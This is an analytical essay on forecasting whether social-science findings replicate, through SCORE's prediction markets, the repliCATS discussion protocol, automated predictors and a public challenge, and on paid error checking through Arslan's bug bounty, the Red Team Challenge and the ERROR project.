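### Discussion in place of trading

The repliCATS team had people discuss claims in small groups using the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes the procedure. Each group member reads the paper and the claim, then privately writes down the lowest plausible probability that the claim will replicate, the highest plausible probability and a best guess, along with reasons. The members then see one another's numbers and reasons and discuss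 them. Afterwards, each member privately gives a revised estimate, and the organizers combine these by formula.

Asking for private estimates first keeps a confident or senior member from swaying the others before they have thought about the claim. The discussion then lets someone who has noticed a problem tell the others, which a trader has no reason to do before buying shares. It also leaves a written record of the reasons, so researchers whose paper is doubted can answer specific objections, which they can't do with only a market price. The team used the protocol on 4,000 claims between 2019 and 2022 and has released the written reasoning and the estimates in a dataset called *repliCATS-SCORE*.

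### About half the papers replicated

In April 2026, nearly seven years after the first forecasts, SCORE's researchers published their main results. Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers. They used the original materials where they could, and reviewers examined each plan in advance. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect as big as the original.

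When each paper is weighted equally, 49% of the papers replicated. About 40% showed no clear effect, and almost 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction from the original. The median effect fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Some decline was to be expected because the replicators tested only positive results. Such a sample includes studies that got a significant result partly by luck but leaves out those that missed a real effect by bad luck. Tyner and colleagues think this explains part of the drop. They also warn that a failed replication does not prove the original wrong, since the two studies may differ in some way that matters. They give the hypothetical example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that showed its participants material about President Obama.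 Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original study was about, and competent researchers may disagree about that.

The result also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures from the research literature, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29% to 75%. The lowest share came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. The highest came from pooling the old and new data and checking whether an effect remained, which is a generous test because the old data had already shown one. SCORE's forecasters knew in advance that statistical significance would settle their bets, but some of those bets would have had a different outcome under another measure.

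The overall rate was very close to the forecasters' average answer of 49% in the opening survey, which they took before seeing any claims. After they had read the claims, the average market price was 54%, according to de Menard. The traders were again too optimistic, but only slightly, and much less so than in the four earlier projects.

The forecasters were less accurate about differences between fields and years. They had expected economics to have the highest replication rate, at 58%, and rates to rise from 43% for the oldest papers to 55% for the newest. Tyner and colleagues found no significant difference between fields or between years. The rate for the 24 economics papers tested was at most 49%. Samples this small could miss real differences, but the results don't support the forecasters' ranking of the fields.

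### How accurate were the forecasts?

Mody and 33 co-authors compared the forecasts with replication results in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. The Center for Open Science announced the main finding as success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, "by best performing metric".

Forecasters had judged 3,000 papers, and SCORE's replicators had completed work on 164, but Mody and colleagues checked the forecasts' accuracy against a subset of only 37 independent replications with high statistical power. With so few replications, one more correct forecast would raise the accuracy score by almost three percentage points.

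The announcement also seems to have swapped the two teams. Mody and colleagues report each team's typical, worst and best accuracy. The best was 76% for the markets and 78% for repliCATS. The table gives their figures, with the percentages converted into numbers of claims.

| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) accuracy | 73% (27 of 37) | 68% (25 of 37) |
| Worst to best accuracy | 68–76% (25 to 28) | 59–78% (22 to 29) |
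| Typical (median) AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Worst to best AUC | 0.72–0.82 | 0.68–0.81 |

The ranges arise because there are many ways to combine a group's answers into one forecast. An organizer can take the plain average, for instance, or give more weight to people who seem surer of themselves. The repliCATS team calculated its forecasts by 38 such methods. Nobody could know which would do best until the replication results were in, and with dozens of methods and 37 claims, one of them was likely to look good partly by luck. Someone choosing a method beforehand should expect a score closer to the median, which is 73% for the markets and 68% for repliCATS.

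Even these figures are rough. With 37 claims, a score of 73% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 57% to 85%, and the teams were only two claims apart. If the 37 were like SCORE's replications as a whole, about half of which succeeded, a forecaster who gave the same answer every time would have got about half right. The forecasters very probably did better than that, but 37 claims are too few to show whether trading beats discussion.

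The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Both teams typically scored 0.76, so their forecasts would be useful to someone deciding which papers to check first.

According to Mody and colleagues, both teams performed within the range of earlier forecasting studies. The markets' 73% matches the figure for the four earlier projects combined. Judging from only 37 results, SCORE's traders did about as well as those in the earlier projects, even though they faced hundreds of claims a month, very few of which would ever pay out.

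### Experienced forecasters and beginners

If a few minutes with a paper are enough, forecasting may not require experts. The COVID-19 preprint study tested this on pandemic research from 2020 that had not yet been peer reviewed. It asked two sets of people, working in groups under the IDEA protocol, to assess 100 claims. The 98 experienced participants had more education, more publications, a better grasp of statistics and higher scores on a research methods quiz than the 88 beginners. Neither set consisted of specialists in the papers' subjects.

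Replicators then tested 35 of the claims, and the organizers kept the 29 replications that were large enough to be informative. The beginners had classified 69% of the claims correctly and the experienced participants 61%. The two groups' forecasts were almost equally far from the outcomes, and the difference was not statistically significant. After discussion, the beginners changed their estimates and their confidence more than the experienced participants did.

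Neither group forecast especially well. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so always predicting success would have been right 66% of the time, which is more accurate than the experienced participants and only slightly less accurate than the beginners. Both groups' forecasts correlated only weakly with the outcomes, at 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants, and with 29 claims neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. The study therefore gives no reason to pay more for experience, but it doesn't show that beginners are good at predicting replication either.

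The paper reviews two earlier studies that also cast doubt on the value of expertise. In one, cancer researchers who had written an average of about 90 papers each predicted whether experiments on mice would replicate. They were right in only 30% of cases, though there were just five experiments and none replicated. In the other, 233 people without expert training, including first-year psychology students, predicted whether 27 social science findings would replicate. Those who read only a plain description were right 59% of the time. Those who were also told how strong the original statistical evidence was, and what that meant, were right 67% of the time.

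## Contests between automated predictors of replication

DARPA paid three teams to try to build a program that predicted replications as well as SCORE's human forecasters. Such a program could assess another thousand papers for very little money. The teams had some reason for optimism. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained a model on simple facts about each study, such as its sample size and effect size. In a preregistered test, the model predicted 71% of replications correctly, about as well as the markets had done.

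### SCORE's automated systems

A team at Pennsylvania State University, led by Sarah Rajtmajer, built Synthetic Markets, in which computer programs trade with one another. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Each program represents one past study whose replication result is known. If that study replicated, the program buys only "yes" shares, and if it failed, only "no" shares. Software reduces each new paper to 41 features, including its statistics, authors, journal and funding. A program buys shares if the new paper is similar enough to its own study, and the similarity required depends on the current price. The final price is the forecast. During training, programs that make money stay in the market, and the software adds slightly altered copies of them.

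Jay Pujara's team at the University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, and James Gentile's team at the company TwoSix Technologies built A+, according to the Center for Open Science. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) lists the main techniques that the three teams used besides trading programs. They used a model that lets a person see which features of a paper raised or lowered its forecast, and software that turns a paper's text into an outline of its argument. They also used a knowledge graph, which is a network of linked facts that software can reason about.

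All three systems failed at the main task of separating findings that replicated from findings that did not. SCORE had thousands of human judgments but few replication results, and the teams designed their systems to predict the experts' judgments. Rajtmajer and colleagues found that the forecasts matched the overall spread of those judgments modestly well. But the experts had typically been right about 70% of the time, so the systems must have missed much of what the experts had noticed about particular papers.

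A program can also learn irrelevant patterns from past papers. Another group trained a model on the text of 388 replicated studies, then used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* reports that some papers appeared more than once in the training data, and that the model's scores were correlated with language style, which has no effect on whether a finding replicates.

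### Markets that mix people and programs

In April 2023 the Penn State group let 97 researchers trade alongside its programs in markets on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, before the replication results were public. Each market ran for 12 hours. Each person had $25 per market and each program had $500, but both could buy only one share at a time. People earned $40, plus the cash they had at the end of one market that the organizers picked at random from the five in a session. For 15 of the claims, the group also ran a market with people only.

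The results don't support Chakravorti and colleagues' conclusion that the mixed markets consistently matched or beat both alternatives. When the programs traded alone, every final price fell between 61 and 76 cents. The programs predicted that all 30 findings would replicate, and 17 did, so they did no better than someone answering "yes" every time. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for comments on unpublished papers, pointed out the narrow price range in July 2026, in a public review they wrote with help from AI models.

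The Brier score gives a fuller comparison because it accounts for how confident each forecast was. Suppose a forecaster gives three claims probabilities of 80%, 60% and 30%, and only the first replicates. The squared gaps between outcome and forecast are (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.163. Confident mistakes worsen the score more. If the forecaster had given the second claim 90% instead of 60%, its squared gap would have been 0.81 and the score would have been 0.313.

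The next table gives Brier scores calculated from the final prices that Chakravorti and colleagues published.

| Forecast | 15 claims with all three kinds of market | All 30 claims |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.244 | no market |
| People and programs | 0.258 | 0.246 |
| Programs only | 0.262 | 0.249 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

On all 30 claims, the mixed markets did no better than a forecaster who knew only the overall replication rate and gave every claim a 57% chance. On the 15 claims where a comparison is possible, people did slightly better without the programs. They may have done better still, because one of the human prices is listed as 23 cents but counted as a prediction of success. If the listed price is wrong and the classification is right, the human score was 0.22 or lower. Fifteen claims are too few to show that people predict better without programs, but these results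 give no evidence that adding programs helped.

A shortage of suitable training data doesn't easily explain the programs' failure. The programs learned from 402 past studies, 252 of them in psychology, yet their average error was largest in that field.

### The public contest

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) was a three-round contest open to anyone, with funding from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. Teams could use any automated method, including large language models, and the Center gave them several hundred past replication results for training. For each new claim, teams received details of the paper, the text of the finding and, where available, the effect size and p-value, and had to give the probability that the claim would replicate. One claim was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (p = 0.006).

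The Center paid prizes to the top three teams in each round. The prizes were $15,000, $12,000 and $6,750 in round 2, and half those amounts in round 3. Each team could enter up to three sets of forecasts per round, and only its best set counted. This slightly inflates the published scores, since a team could not know beforehand which of its sets would do best.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
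| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the replications | SCORE | SCORE | A project on health behavior |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that scored better than 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In round 1, every team did better than random numbers, which would score about 0.33 on average, but worse than answering 50% every time. The Center noted that answering 50% is also much cheaper than building an AI system.

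This was a surprisingly poor result, because the teams had many of the p-values, and p-values alone can predict replication fairly well. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) converts a p-value into a probability of replication by estimating how large the true effects in a field tend to be. In experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has about a 25% chance of replicating in a new study of the same size. The chance is 40% at a p-value of 0.01 and reaches 80% only when the p-value is below 0.00006. In three of the earlier replication projects, on psychology, economics, and experiments from Nature and Science, this method had a smaller average squared error than the prediction markets.

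The same p-value can imply different chances of replication in different kinds of research. Vu and Faridani estimate that a result with a p-value of 0.05 has a 34% chance of replicating in randomized trials in economics and a 43% to 50% chance in several kinds of study that use observational data. SCORE's claims came from many fields and drew on experiments, surveys and government statistics, so a rule that worked for laboratory experiments might not have worked for them.

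After round 1, the Center for Open Science released the results so that teams could train on 132 more SCORE claims. In round 2, every team's best set of forecasts scored better than 0.25, including those of all eight teams that had returned from round 1. The Center reported that about 78% of the claims in the top-rated fifth replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom-rated fifth. A funder who wanted to find weak studies and could afford to repeat 26 of the 130 would expect about 12 failures by choosing at random and about 17 by choosing the bottom-rated fifth.

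A score below 0.25 is still easy to achieve, since answering 55% for every claim in round 2 would have scored 0.2475. The Center wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone treats automated prediction as a practical way to evaluate research. Its preprint on the first two rounds, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that the models' median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, and their median AUC, which measures how well the forecasts rank the claims, rose from 0.53 to 0.66. SCORE's human forecasters typically reached an AUC of 0.76, but on a small set of high-powered replications whose results were probably easier to predict. The preprint also reports that the best round 2 models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison.

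It's hard to tell what the successful teams did differently. The rules require every team to publish a description of its methods after the contest, but the Center's August 2026 account of the final round doesn't name the winners or explain how their models worked. The Center said it would publish a fuller analysis in the fall.

### Why the forecasts got worse in round 3

In round 3 only eight of the 15 teams beat 0.25, and some scored much worse. The Center for Open Science looked for the reason by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

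Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

*Uncertainty* depends only on the share of claims that replicate, and is highest when that share is 50%. *Resolution* measures how far the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that don't, and is unrelated to settling a bet. *Calibration error* measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the actual replication rates. If only half of the claims a team rates at 80% replicate, the team is badly calibrated.

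Suppose a team rates ten claims at 70% and another ten at 40%. If seven of the first group and four of the second replicate, the team is perfectly calibrated. The overall rate is 55%, so uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Each group's rate is 15 points from the overall rate, so resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225. The Brier score is 0.2475 − 0.0225 = 0.225.

Now suppose the team makes the same forecasts for twenty claims in a new field, where findings are ten percentage points less likely to replicate. Six claims in the first group and three in the second replicate. Resolution stays the same because the two groups are still 30 points apart, and uncertainty stays the same because the overall rate of 45% is as close to 50% as before. But every forecast is ten points too high, which adds a calibration error of 0.1² = 0.01 and raises the score to 0.235.

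Something similar happened in the contest. Uncertainty was almost identical in all three rounds. Resolution fell somewhat between rounds 2 and 3, since 61% of the top-rated claims and 29% of the bottom-rated ones replicated. The Center thinks calibration may have mattered more. The teams had trained on SCORE results, where slightly over half of the findings replicated, but only 46% did in round 3.

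As the invented example shows, though, a drop of that size adds only about 0.01 to the Brier score. That could move a team from just below 0.25 to just above it, but it can't explain the worst scores. Overconfidence is a more likely cause of those, because the claims that teams rated most likely to replicate replicated much less often than forecast, and confident mistakes raise the Brier score most.

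Chance may also have played a large part. The teams made forecasts for 46 claims, but only 41 had completed replications. If four more of those 41 had succeeded, the replication rate would have been 56%, slightly above the rate in round 2. The sample shrank and six of the 15 teams were new, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

The replication results are imperfect too. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) examined SCORE's 13 measures of success and found that none was reliable with studies of typical size. Even a model that judged perfectly which effects are real would therefore sometimes lose points, for example by doubting a finding that replicated by luck.

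AI has improved since these tests. The Penn State markets date from 2023, and the contest's last entries were due on June 1, 2026. In a July 2026 report cited in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, on a general forecasting test. Current models might also be better at predicting replications, but it would still take settled cases to show whether their probabilities can be trusted in a new field. The contest's teams had hundreds of replication results to learn from, yet many teams' forecasts were badly calibrated when the subject changed to health behavior. No comparable collection of settled cases exists for claims that an AI system's safeguards will hold. A developer also could not learn what to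 fix from a model's forecast or a market price, but might from an AI tool that searched the test logs for errors.

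## The ERROR bounty: a field trial of paying reviewers to check papers

Someone has to go through a paper's data and code to tell its authors which part is wrong. Since February 2024, ERROR has paid people to do this for influential papers, starting with psychology. Its organizers planned about 100 reviews in four years. By July 2025 they had published four, one of which found an error in a main conclusion.

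### Arslan's price list

Ruben Arslan, a psychologist who later helped to found ERROR, first tried the idea on himself. He had put an anonymous form online where anyone could report mistakes in his work, but it brought in only one report. That report was a good one and led to a published correction. By 2020 he had set aside €2,500 from an open science fellowship to reward people who found errors in his papers, preprints and blog posts. Arslan, in *Bug Bounty Program*, offers these basic rewards:

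| Flaw | Reward |
|---|---|
| Code that doesn't run without adjustments | €10 |
| Coding error that changes a number in the supplement | €10 |
| Result that other reasonable analyses would change substantially | €20 |
| Coding error that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion | €50 |
| Better statistical method that leads to a different conclusion | €100 |
| Coding error that changes a conclusion | €200 |
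| Coding error that changes the main conclusion | €400 |

He pays more for errors in preprints because he wants to hear about them before a journal publishes the paper. The reward for finding a typo or missing citation is a beer.

A coding error that changes a conclusion earns twice as much as a better statistical method that changes one. Arslan explains that he based the sums on how objectively he thinks someone can establish a flaw, as well as on how serious it is. A missing citation can be serious, but he kept the reward low to avoid tempting either side to haggle. Reinhart and Rogoff's weighting of New Zealand would fall under the €100 item for better statistical methods, and someone would first have to decide whether the alternative weighting was better.

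Arslan makes that decision himself for his own papers. He promises either to pay within two months or to argue that the reported bug isn't one, and to post a note about it on his website. This is reasonable for someone who volunteered and wants to hear about his mistakes, but it would be less reassuring from an author or AI developer who had a lot to lose by admitting one.

### The Red Team Challenge

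In May 2020, Arslan became the judge of errors in a study by the psychologist Nicholas Coles and three co-authors. They had finished the study and were ready to submit it to a journal, but agreed to let five paid critics examine it first. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) describe the process in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*.

Twenty-two people volunteered after a call on blogs and social media. The organizers drew five at random to fill five roles. Four covered the study's subject (emotion), design, statistics and code reproducibility, and the fifth was a wildcard. The wildcard went to a doctoral student in bioinformatics, who recalls that no journal had ever asked him to review a paper (Lubiana, 2020, *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)*). Each critic received $200, full access to the materials, data and code, and three weeks to report errors. For every distinct critical error, the organizers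 also gave money to charity.

Arslan was a suitable arbiter partly because he was hard to please. He writes in *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team* (2020), a post on Gelman's blog, that the colleague who asked him to arbitrate had heard him express doubts about that colleague's research plans at a conference.

The critics sent in 107 reports. Arslan read them along with the authors' responses and accepted 18 distinct issues as critical, although Lakens and Tiokhin give the number as 19 elsewhere in their post. The other reports repeated an issue or didn't meet the standard. He judged about six reports for each critical issue he accepted.

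He rated five issues as major, meaning they might invalidate the study's inferences, and valued them at $100 each. Two were previously unknown weaknesses in the way the experiment manipulated its key variable. The others were a poor calculation of how many participants the study needed, a misreported statistical test in the supplement, and missing information about the sample. Smaller problems were worth $10 or $20. The donations came to $660, and with the critics' fees the challenge cost $1,660, or about $92 per critical issue. This excludes the time Arslan and the authors spent on 107 reports.

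Coles and his co-authors postponed their submission and began a new study to address some of the problems, which they could do because the paper wasn't yet published. But they had already collected the data for their original study, and Lakens and Tiokhin think criticism would have helped more before that study began.

The organizers had considered offering the critics co-authorship, but that would have given critics who wanted the publication a reason not to discredit the paper. They also decided against paying only for errors, because they feared, "naively" as they later put it, that there might be few to find. In interviews afterwards, the critics said the bonuses, which went to charity, had not motivated them much, and that they were happy to look for problems in return for decent pay. This doesn't show that bonuses paid to the critics themselves would be useless.

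Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that such a review can be done. The review covered one manuscript, whose authors had asked for criticism. ERROR set out to do something similar for published papers whose authors had not asked for it.

### How an ERROR review works

Malte Elson runs ERROR with Arslan and Ian Hussey, who studies research methods at Bern. According to Nature, they look for papers that other researchers keep citing and that were published in respected psychology journals since January 2015. An error in such a paper has probably misled more people than an error in a paper few people read.

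The organizers then ask the authors for permission. Elson gives two reasons for this in *The ERROR project*, a July 2025 post on Gelman's blog. Reviewers often can't get the data and code without the authors' help, and he thinks researchers would be less willing to tolerate a program that checked papers without asking. According to the project's page at the University of Bern, authors who agree commit to taking appropriate action if the review recommends it.

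Next, the organizers look for a reviewer who has the technical skills and no conflict of interest. The reviewer's task differs from ordinary peer review. Russell Poldrack, a Stanford neuroscientist who did the first ERROR review, said in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that he was checking whether the author had done the work correctly, not looking for weaknesses in the study's design or interpretation. Reviewers look for mistakes in the code, differences between the code and what the paper describes, statistics that don't support the conclusions, and inaccurate citations.

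ERROR passes questions and answers between the reviewer and the authors, who can reply to the finished report. A recommender acting for ERROR then decides how serious the errors are and what the authors should do about them. ERROR publishes the report, any reply and the recommendation together.

The recommender has no power over the journal. Even the strongest verdict is only advice to the authors, who may choose not to ask for a correction, and the editor may refuse if they do ask.

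ERROR thus chooses the paper, finds the reviewer, judges the errors and pays for them, which gives it conflicting interests. A severe verdict costs the program money but helps the organizers with one of their aims, persuading research funders that error checks are worth paying for. Publishing the whole file is a useful safeguard, because anyone can read the evidence and dispute a verdict they think is too harsh or too lenient. AI developers may be unable to offer this safeguard for a safety case if the logs that prove a flaw also reveal how to attack a waterworks.

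The reviewer, too, has a reason to exaggerate. Digital Science's *The TL;DR on… ERROR*, a company blog post, reports a worry that people might look for errors for profit rather than for the good of science. But exaggerating earns the reviewer money only if it convinces the recommender, and the reviewer's reasoning will later be public. A commenter on Gelman's blog suggested that an author could plant an error and split the bounty with a friend who finds it. The organizers answered that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. The author would also have to wait for the flawed paper to become influential, and the bounty is only a few thousand francs.

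### What the work pays

Published accounts of the payments differ. The Swiss research magazine Horizons (2024) reported between 250 and 2,000 francs for anyone who finds a mistake, while Nature, which interviewed the organizers, reported a fee of up to 1,000 francs and a bonus of up to 2,500. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP supports the higher figures. It gives a minimum of $285, or about 250 francs, for a reviewer who finds nothing, and an extra $2,835, or about 2,500 francs, when a review leads to a recommendation to retract the paper. The scale then looks like this, in Swiss francs:

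| Result of the review | Reviewer | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 250 to 1,000 | 500 |
| Minor errors, which leave the main conclusions standing | The fee and a small bonus | 500 |
| A major error, which affects a core conclusion | The fee and a larger bonus | 250 |
| Errors that lead ERROR to recommend retraction | The fee and up to 2,500 | 250 |

ERROR pays authors 250 francs for answering questions and supplying data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds nothing worse than minor errors.

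The reviewer's hourly pay depends on how long the work takes. An ordinary peer review takes about six hours, but Herndon spent a semester on Reinhart and Rogoff's paper. The next table shows hourly pay in francs if an ERROR review takes half a week, one week or two weeks of full-time work.

| Payment | 20 hours | 40 hours | 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fee, no bonus (250) | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Highest fee, no bonus (1,000) | 50 | 25 | 13 |
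| Highest fee and highest bonus (3,500) | 175 | 88 | 44 |

Jan Wessel, the author of the first paper that ERROR reviewed, thought $1,000 might tempt a postdoctoral researcher who earns $58,000 a year, or about $28 an hour. At the August 2024 exchange rate, 1,000 francs for a 40-hour review is about $29 an hour, so the postdoc would earn about their usual wage for a week of extra work. The bonus could triple that, but only if the paper turned out to be badly wrong, which the reviewer can't know when accepting the job.

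ERROR's budget is 250,000 francs, or 2,500 for each of the 100 planned reviews. A review that finds nothing costs at most 1,500 francs, including the authors' share, and the most expensive possible review costs 3,750. If small bonuses are left out, the budget would cover 100 reviews even if about 44 earned the maximum. The first four reviews can't have cost more than 15,000 francs in fees and bonuses, or 6% of the total, so a lack of money to pay reviewers doesn't explain why ERROR has fallen far behind its plan.

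The SCORE team put the cost of a forecast at about $660 and a replication at about $10,000. ERROR's 2,500 francs, or roughly $2,900, falls between the two, though that figure probably leaves out much of the organizers' time.

### Wessel's paper: many small slips

ERROR posted its first report in May 2024, on a 2018 paper by Wessel about a common test of self-control. In the test, people press a button when they see one signal and hold back when they see another. Wessel argued that the test measures holding back only if the second signal is rarer than the first and the signals follow one another quickly. He also reviewed the literature and found that about 40% of studies used unsuitable settings.

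Poldrack concentrated on the literature review and checked 10% of the papers in it. He found that Wessel had overlooked some papers, copied some values incorrectly and made a coding mistake in one figure. None of this affected the results. Wessel told the journal's editor, who decided that the errors didn't need a correction.

Checking a tenth of the entries works well for estimating how common small slips are, but it can easily miss rare, serious mistakes. If ten serious mistakes were scattered at random through a large dataset, a 10% sample would miss all of them about 35% of the time.

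Wessel then had his trainees check every paper in the literature review again. They found more mistakes but also made new ones. He calculated the chance that errors remained, and the press has reported two different results. The Transmitter reported a 52% chance that Wessel and a trainee had made the same error, so that neither noticed it. Nature reported a 96% chance that the dataset still contained at least one error that ERROR's review had missed. Both figures can be correct, because a shared error is only one way for a mistake to survive.

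Neither figure means that the paper's conclusion is probably wrong. If mistakes occur independently, a 96% chance of at least one corresponds to an average of about three, and a 52% chance to an average of less than one. A few miscopied values would hardly change an estimate that 40% of studies used poor settings. But a bounty program that certified papers as free of errors would nearly always be wrong.

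This was also a very friendly trial. Wessel had gone to college with Elson, and they chose the paper together. Wessel wanted one he had written alone, so that no former student still looking for a permanent job would share the blame. He had already put the data and analysis code online, as the Wessel Lab's *Open science* page shows.

### Hehman's paper: a major error

In January 2025 ERROR announced the first major error it had found, in a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman, Jessica Flake and Jimmy Calanchini on police killings in the United States. The paper compared regions to test whether police killed disproportionately many Black people where White residents showed more racial bias on the Implicit Association Test, which infers bias from how quickly people sort words and pictures. The paper concluded that White residents' prejudice and stereotypes were both associated with disproportionate killing,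 even after accounting for the makeup of the population.

Will Lowe, who reviewed the paper, found that its measure of disproportion, a difference between two percentages, does not fully remove the effect of population.

For example, suppose police everywhere kill Black residents at twice the rate of other residents. In a region where 5% of residents are Black, about 9.5% of those killed will be Black, which is 4.5 percentage points above their share of the population. In a region where 30% of residents are Black, the figure will be about 46%, or 16 points above. The second region looks much worse on this measure, although police kill Black residents at twice the rate of others in both. If White residents' test scores are also higher in regions with larger Black populations, the scores will seem to predict disproportionate killing when they are only correlated with the Black share of the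 population.

With a model that handled population better, the association between killings and racial prejudice was no longer statistically significant, but the association with a stereotype linking Black people with weapons remained. In *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)*, the recommender concluded that the paper contained a major error affecting a core conclusion, advised the authors to seek a correction, and asked them to acknowledge the errors in any future discussion of the paper.

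This case was harder to judge than a spreadsheet formula that stops at the wrong row. The recommender had to decide whether the new model was better and how readers would understand a sentence in the paper's abstract. One of the two associations in that sentence survived, so a more lenient recommender might have called the error moderate. A result that loses statistical significance in a better analysis may also still be true. The decision seems sound, because the paper had claimed to rule out population as an explanation and had not done so. But a checker with a list of mistakes to look for might have missed this one, and the recommender relied partly on what the decision calls ERROR's "emergent guidelines".

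Under Arslan's price list, finding this flaw would probably have earned €100, a quarter of the top reward, for showing that a better statistical method leads to a different conclusion. ERROR pays more when an error does more damage to the paper's conclusions, so it rewards difficult findings like this one better. But its recommenders must then settle the kind of argument that Arslan's prices were meant to discourage.

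The authors made the case easier by publicly accepting the verdict. If they had fought it, the recommender's authority would have faced a much harder test. Hehman discussed the verdict in a series of posts, and other researchers praised him for it. Another post, apparently from one of his co-authors, advised colleagues to make every step reproducible, from downloading and merging the data to the final analysis.

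### Four reviews are too few to give an error rate

In a July 2025 post, Elson counted four completed reviews, which had found one major error. A comment under the post quotes another review, of Fernbach and colleagues' 2019 paper on genetically modified foods. The reviewer found a few probable typos and suggested that an independent researcher could catch such mistakes before authors submit a paper.

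The rate of one in four comes from only four reviews, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The program's two major goals are to learn how common errors are and whether finding them is worth the money, according to Elson, Hussey and colleagues in their 2026 talk *ERЯOR*. At 2,500 francs a review, finding one major error would cost 10,000 francs if a quarter of papers had one, but could cost anywhere from about 3,000 to 400,000 francs across the range of rates compatible with the four reviews.

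The benefits are just as hard to estimate. Elson argues that funders pay for an error twice, once for the faulty research and again because they could have funded something better. Elson and colleagues would also count later grants for projects that build on the mistake. A review saves the money for those projects only if researchers see it before they start and change their plans because of it. A correction to a paper that people have cited for seven years may come too late for many of these projects.

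A larger sample would still include only papers whose authors agreed to take part. By August 2024, ERROR had selected 134 papers, and only 17 authors (13%) had agreed. Few authors answered the emails. Some said the data no longer existed or couldn't be found, and others said they couldn't legally share data with outsiders. Some of the legal obstacles have technical workarounds, but Elson told Nature that he doesn't push authors on this.

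Authors who agree to a review are probably more confident in their work and better at keeping records than those who ignore the email. If so, their papers contain fewer serious errors than influential papers in general, and ERROR will underestimate the base rate even if it reaches 100 reviews. The payment of 250 to 500 francs is unlikely to persuade many reluctant authors, because for a well-known researcher it's small compared with the risk of a public finding that an influential paper is wrong.

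The organizers could instead review papers that already have public data, without asking the authors. They would lose the authors' help in understanding the files, and perhaps some goodwill, but authors could no longer keep a paper out of the sample by ignoring an email.

### Why there are too few reviewers

ERROR also completed few reviews of the papers it did have, which the authors' reluctance doesn't explain. According to The Transmitter, one review was complete and 12 more were under way by June 2024. In August the organizers hoped to assign the first 20 papers to reviewers that month and to post three more reports in September. Eleven months later they had published three more in total. At the pace of its first 17 months, the program would finish about 11 reviews by January 2028, when its funding ends.

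In April 2026 the magazine Science reported that ERROR had too few reviewers and planned to publish its reviews in a new journal. The shortage is real, but ERROR has paid all its reviewers on the same modest scale, so we can't tell from its experience what would happen if it paid more. The article's headline, which said that cash "doesn't work", therefore goes too far. To find out, the organizers could offer half of the suitable candidates 1,000 francs and the other half 4,000, and compare how many accept. They could afford this, because their original budget would allow 10,000 francs per review if they expected to finish only 25.

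Low pay alone is a plausible explanation. A postdoc's ordinary hourly wage is little incentive to do a week of difficult extra work, especially for people with full-time jobs. Poldrack, a professor at Stanford, said he took part because it sounded fun. He doubted that journals could add error checks to ordinary peer review, because they already struggle to find reviewers. But he agreed with Wessel that a large enough payment might work.

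Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Hussey told Nature that a reviewer may need more technical knowledge than the authors, because it takes experience to know which errors are likely. The reviewer must also understand the paper's methods and have no ties to its authors, which rules out many people in a small field. Higher fees might draw qualified people away from other work but would not quickly produce more of them. Hussey has taught a master's course on error detection at Bern since 2023, and King's College London ran a similar one at a summer school in 2024.

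Reviewing also carries a career risk for junior researchers. Poldrack and Lowe are both named in connection with their reviews, and a doctoral student named in the same way might later need a job or a grant from someone whose paper they had criticized. The authors' consent should reduce this risk, and Hehman's response shows that criticism can go well, but reviewers must accept the job before they know how the authors will react.

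The Red Team Challenge had no such shortage: 22 people volunteered for five places paying $200 each. But those places were easier to fill, because the critics worked as a team on a single manuscript and the organizers could choose among whoever volunteered. ERROR has to find a suitable person for each new paper, and someone who can check a study of brain activity may not be able to check one on police killings. The comparison suggests that finding the right person matters at least as much as the size of the fee, but nobody has tested the two separately.

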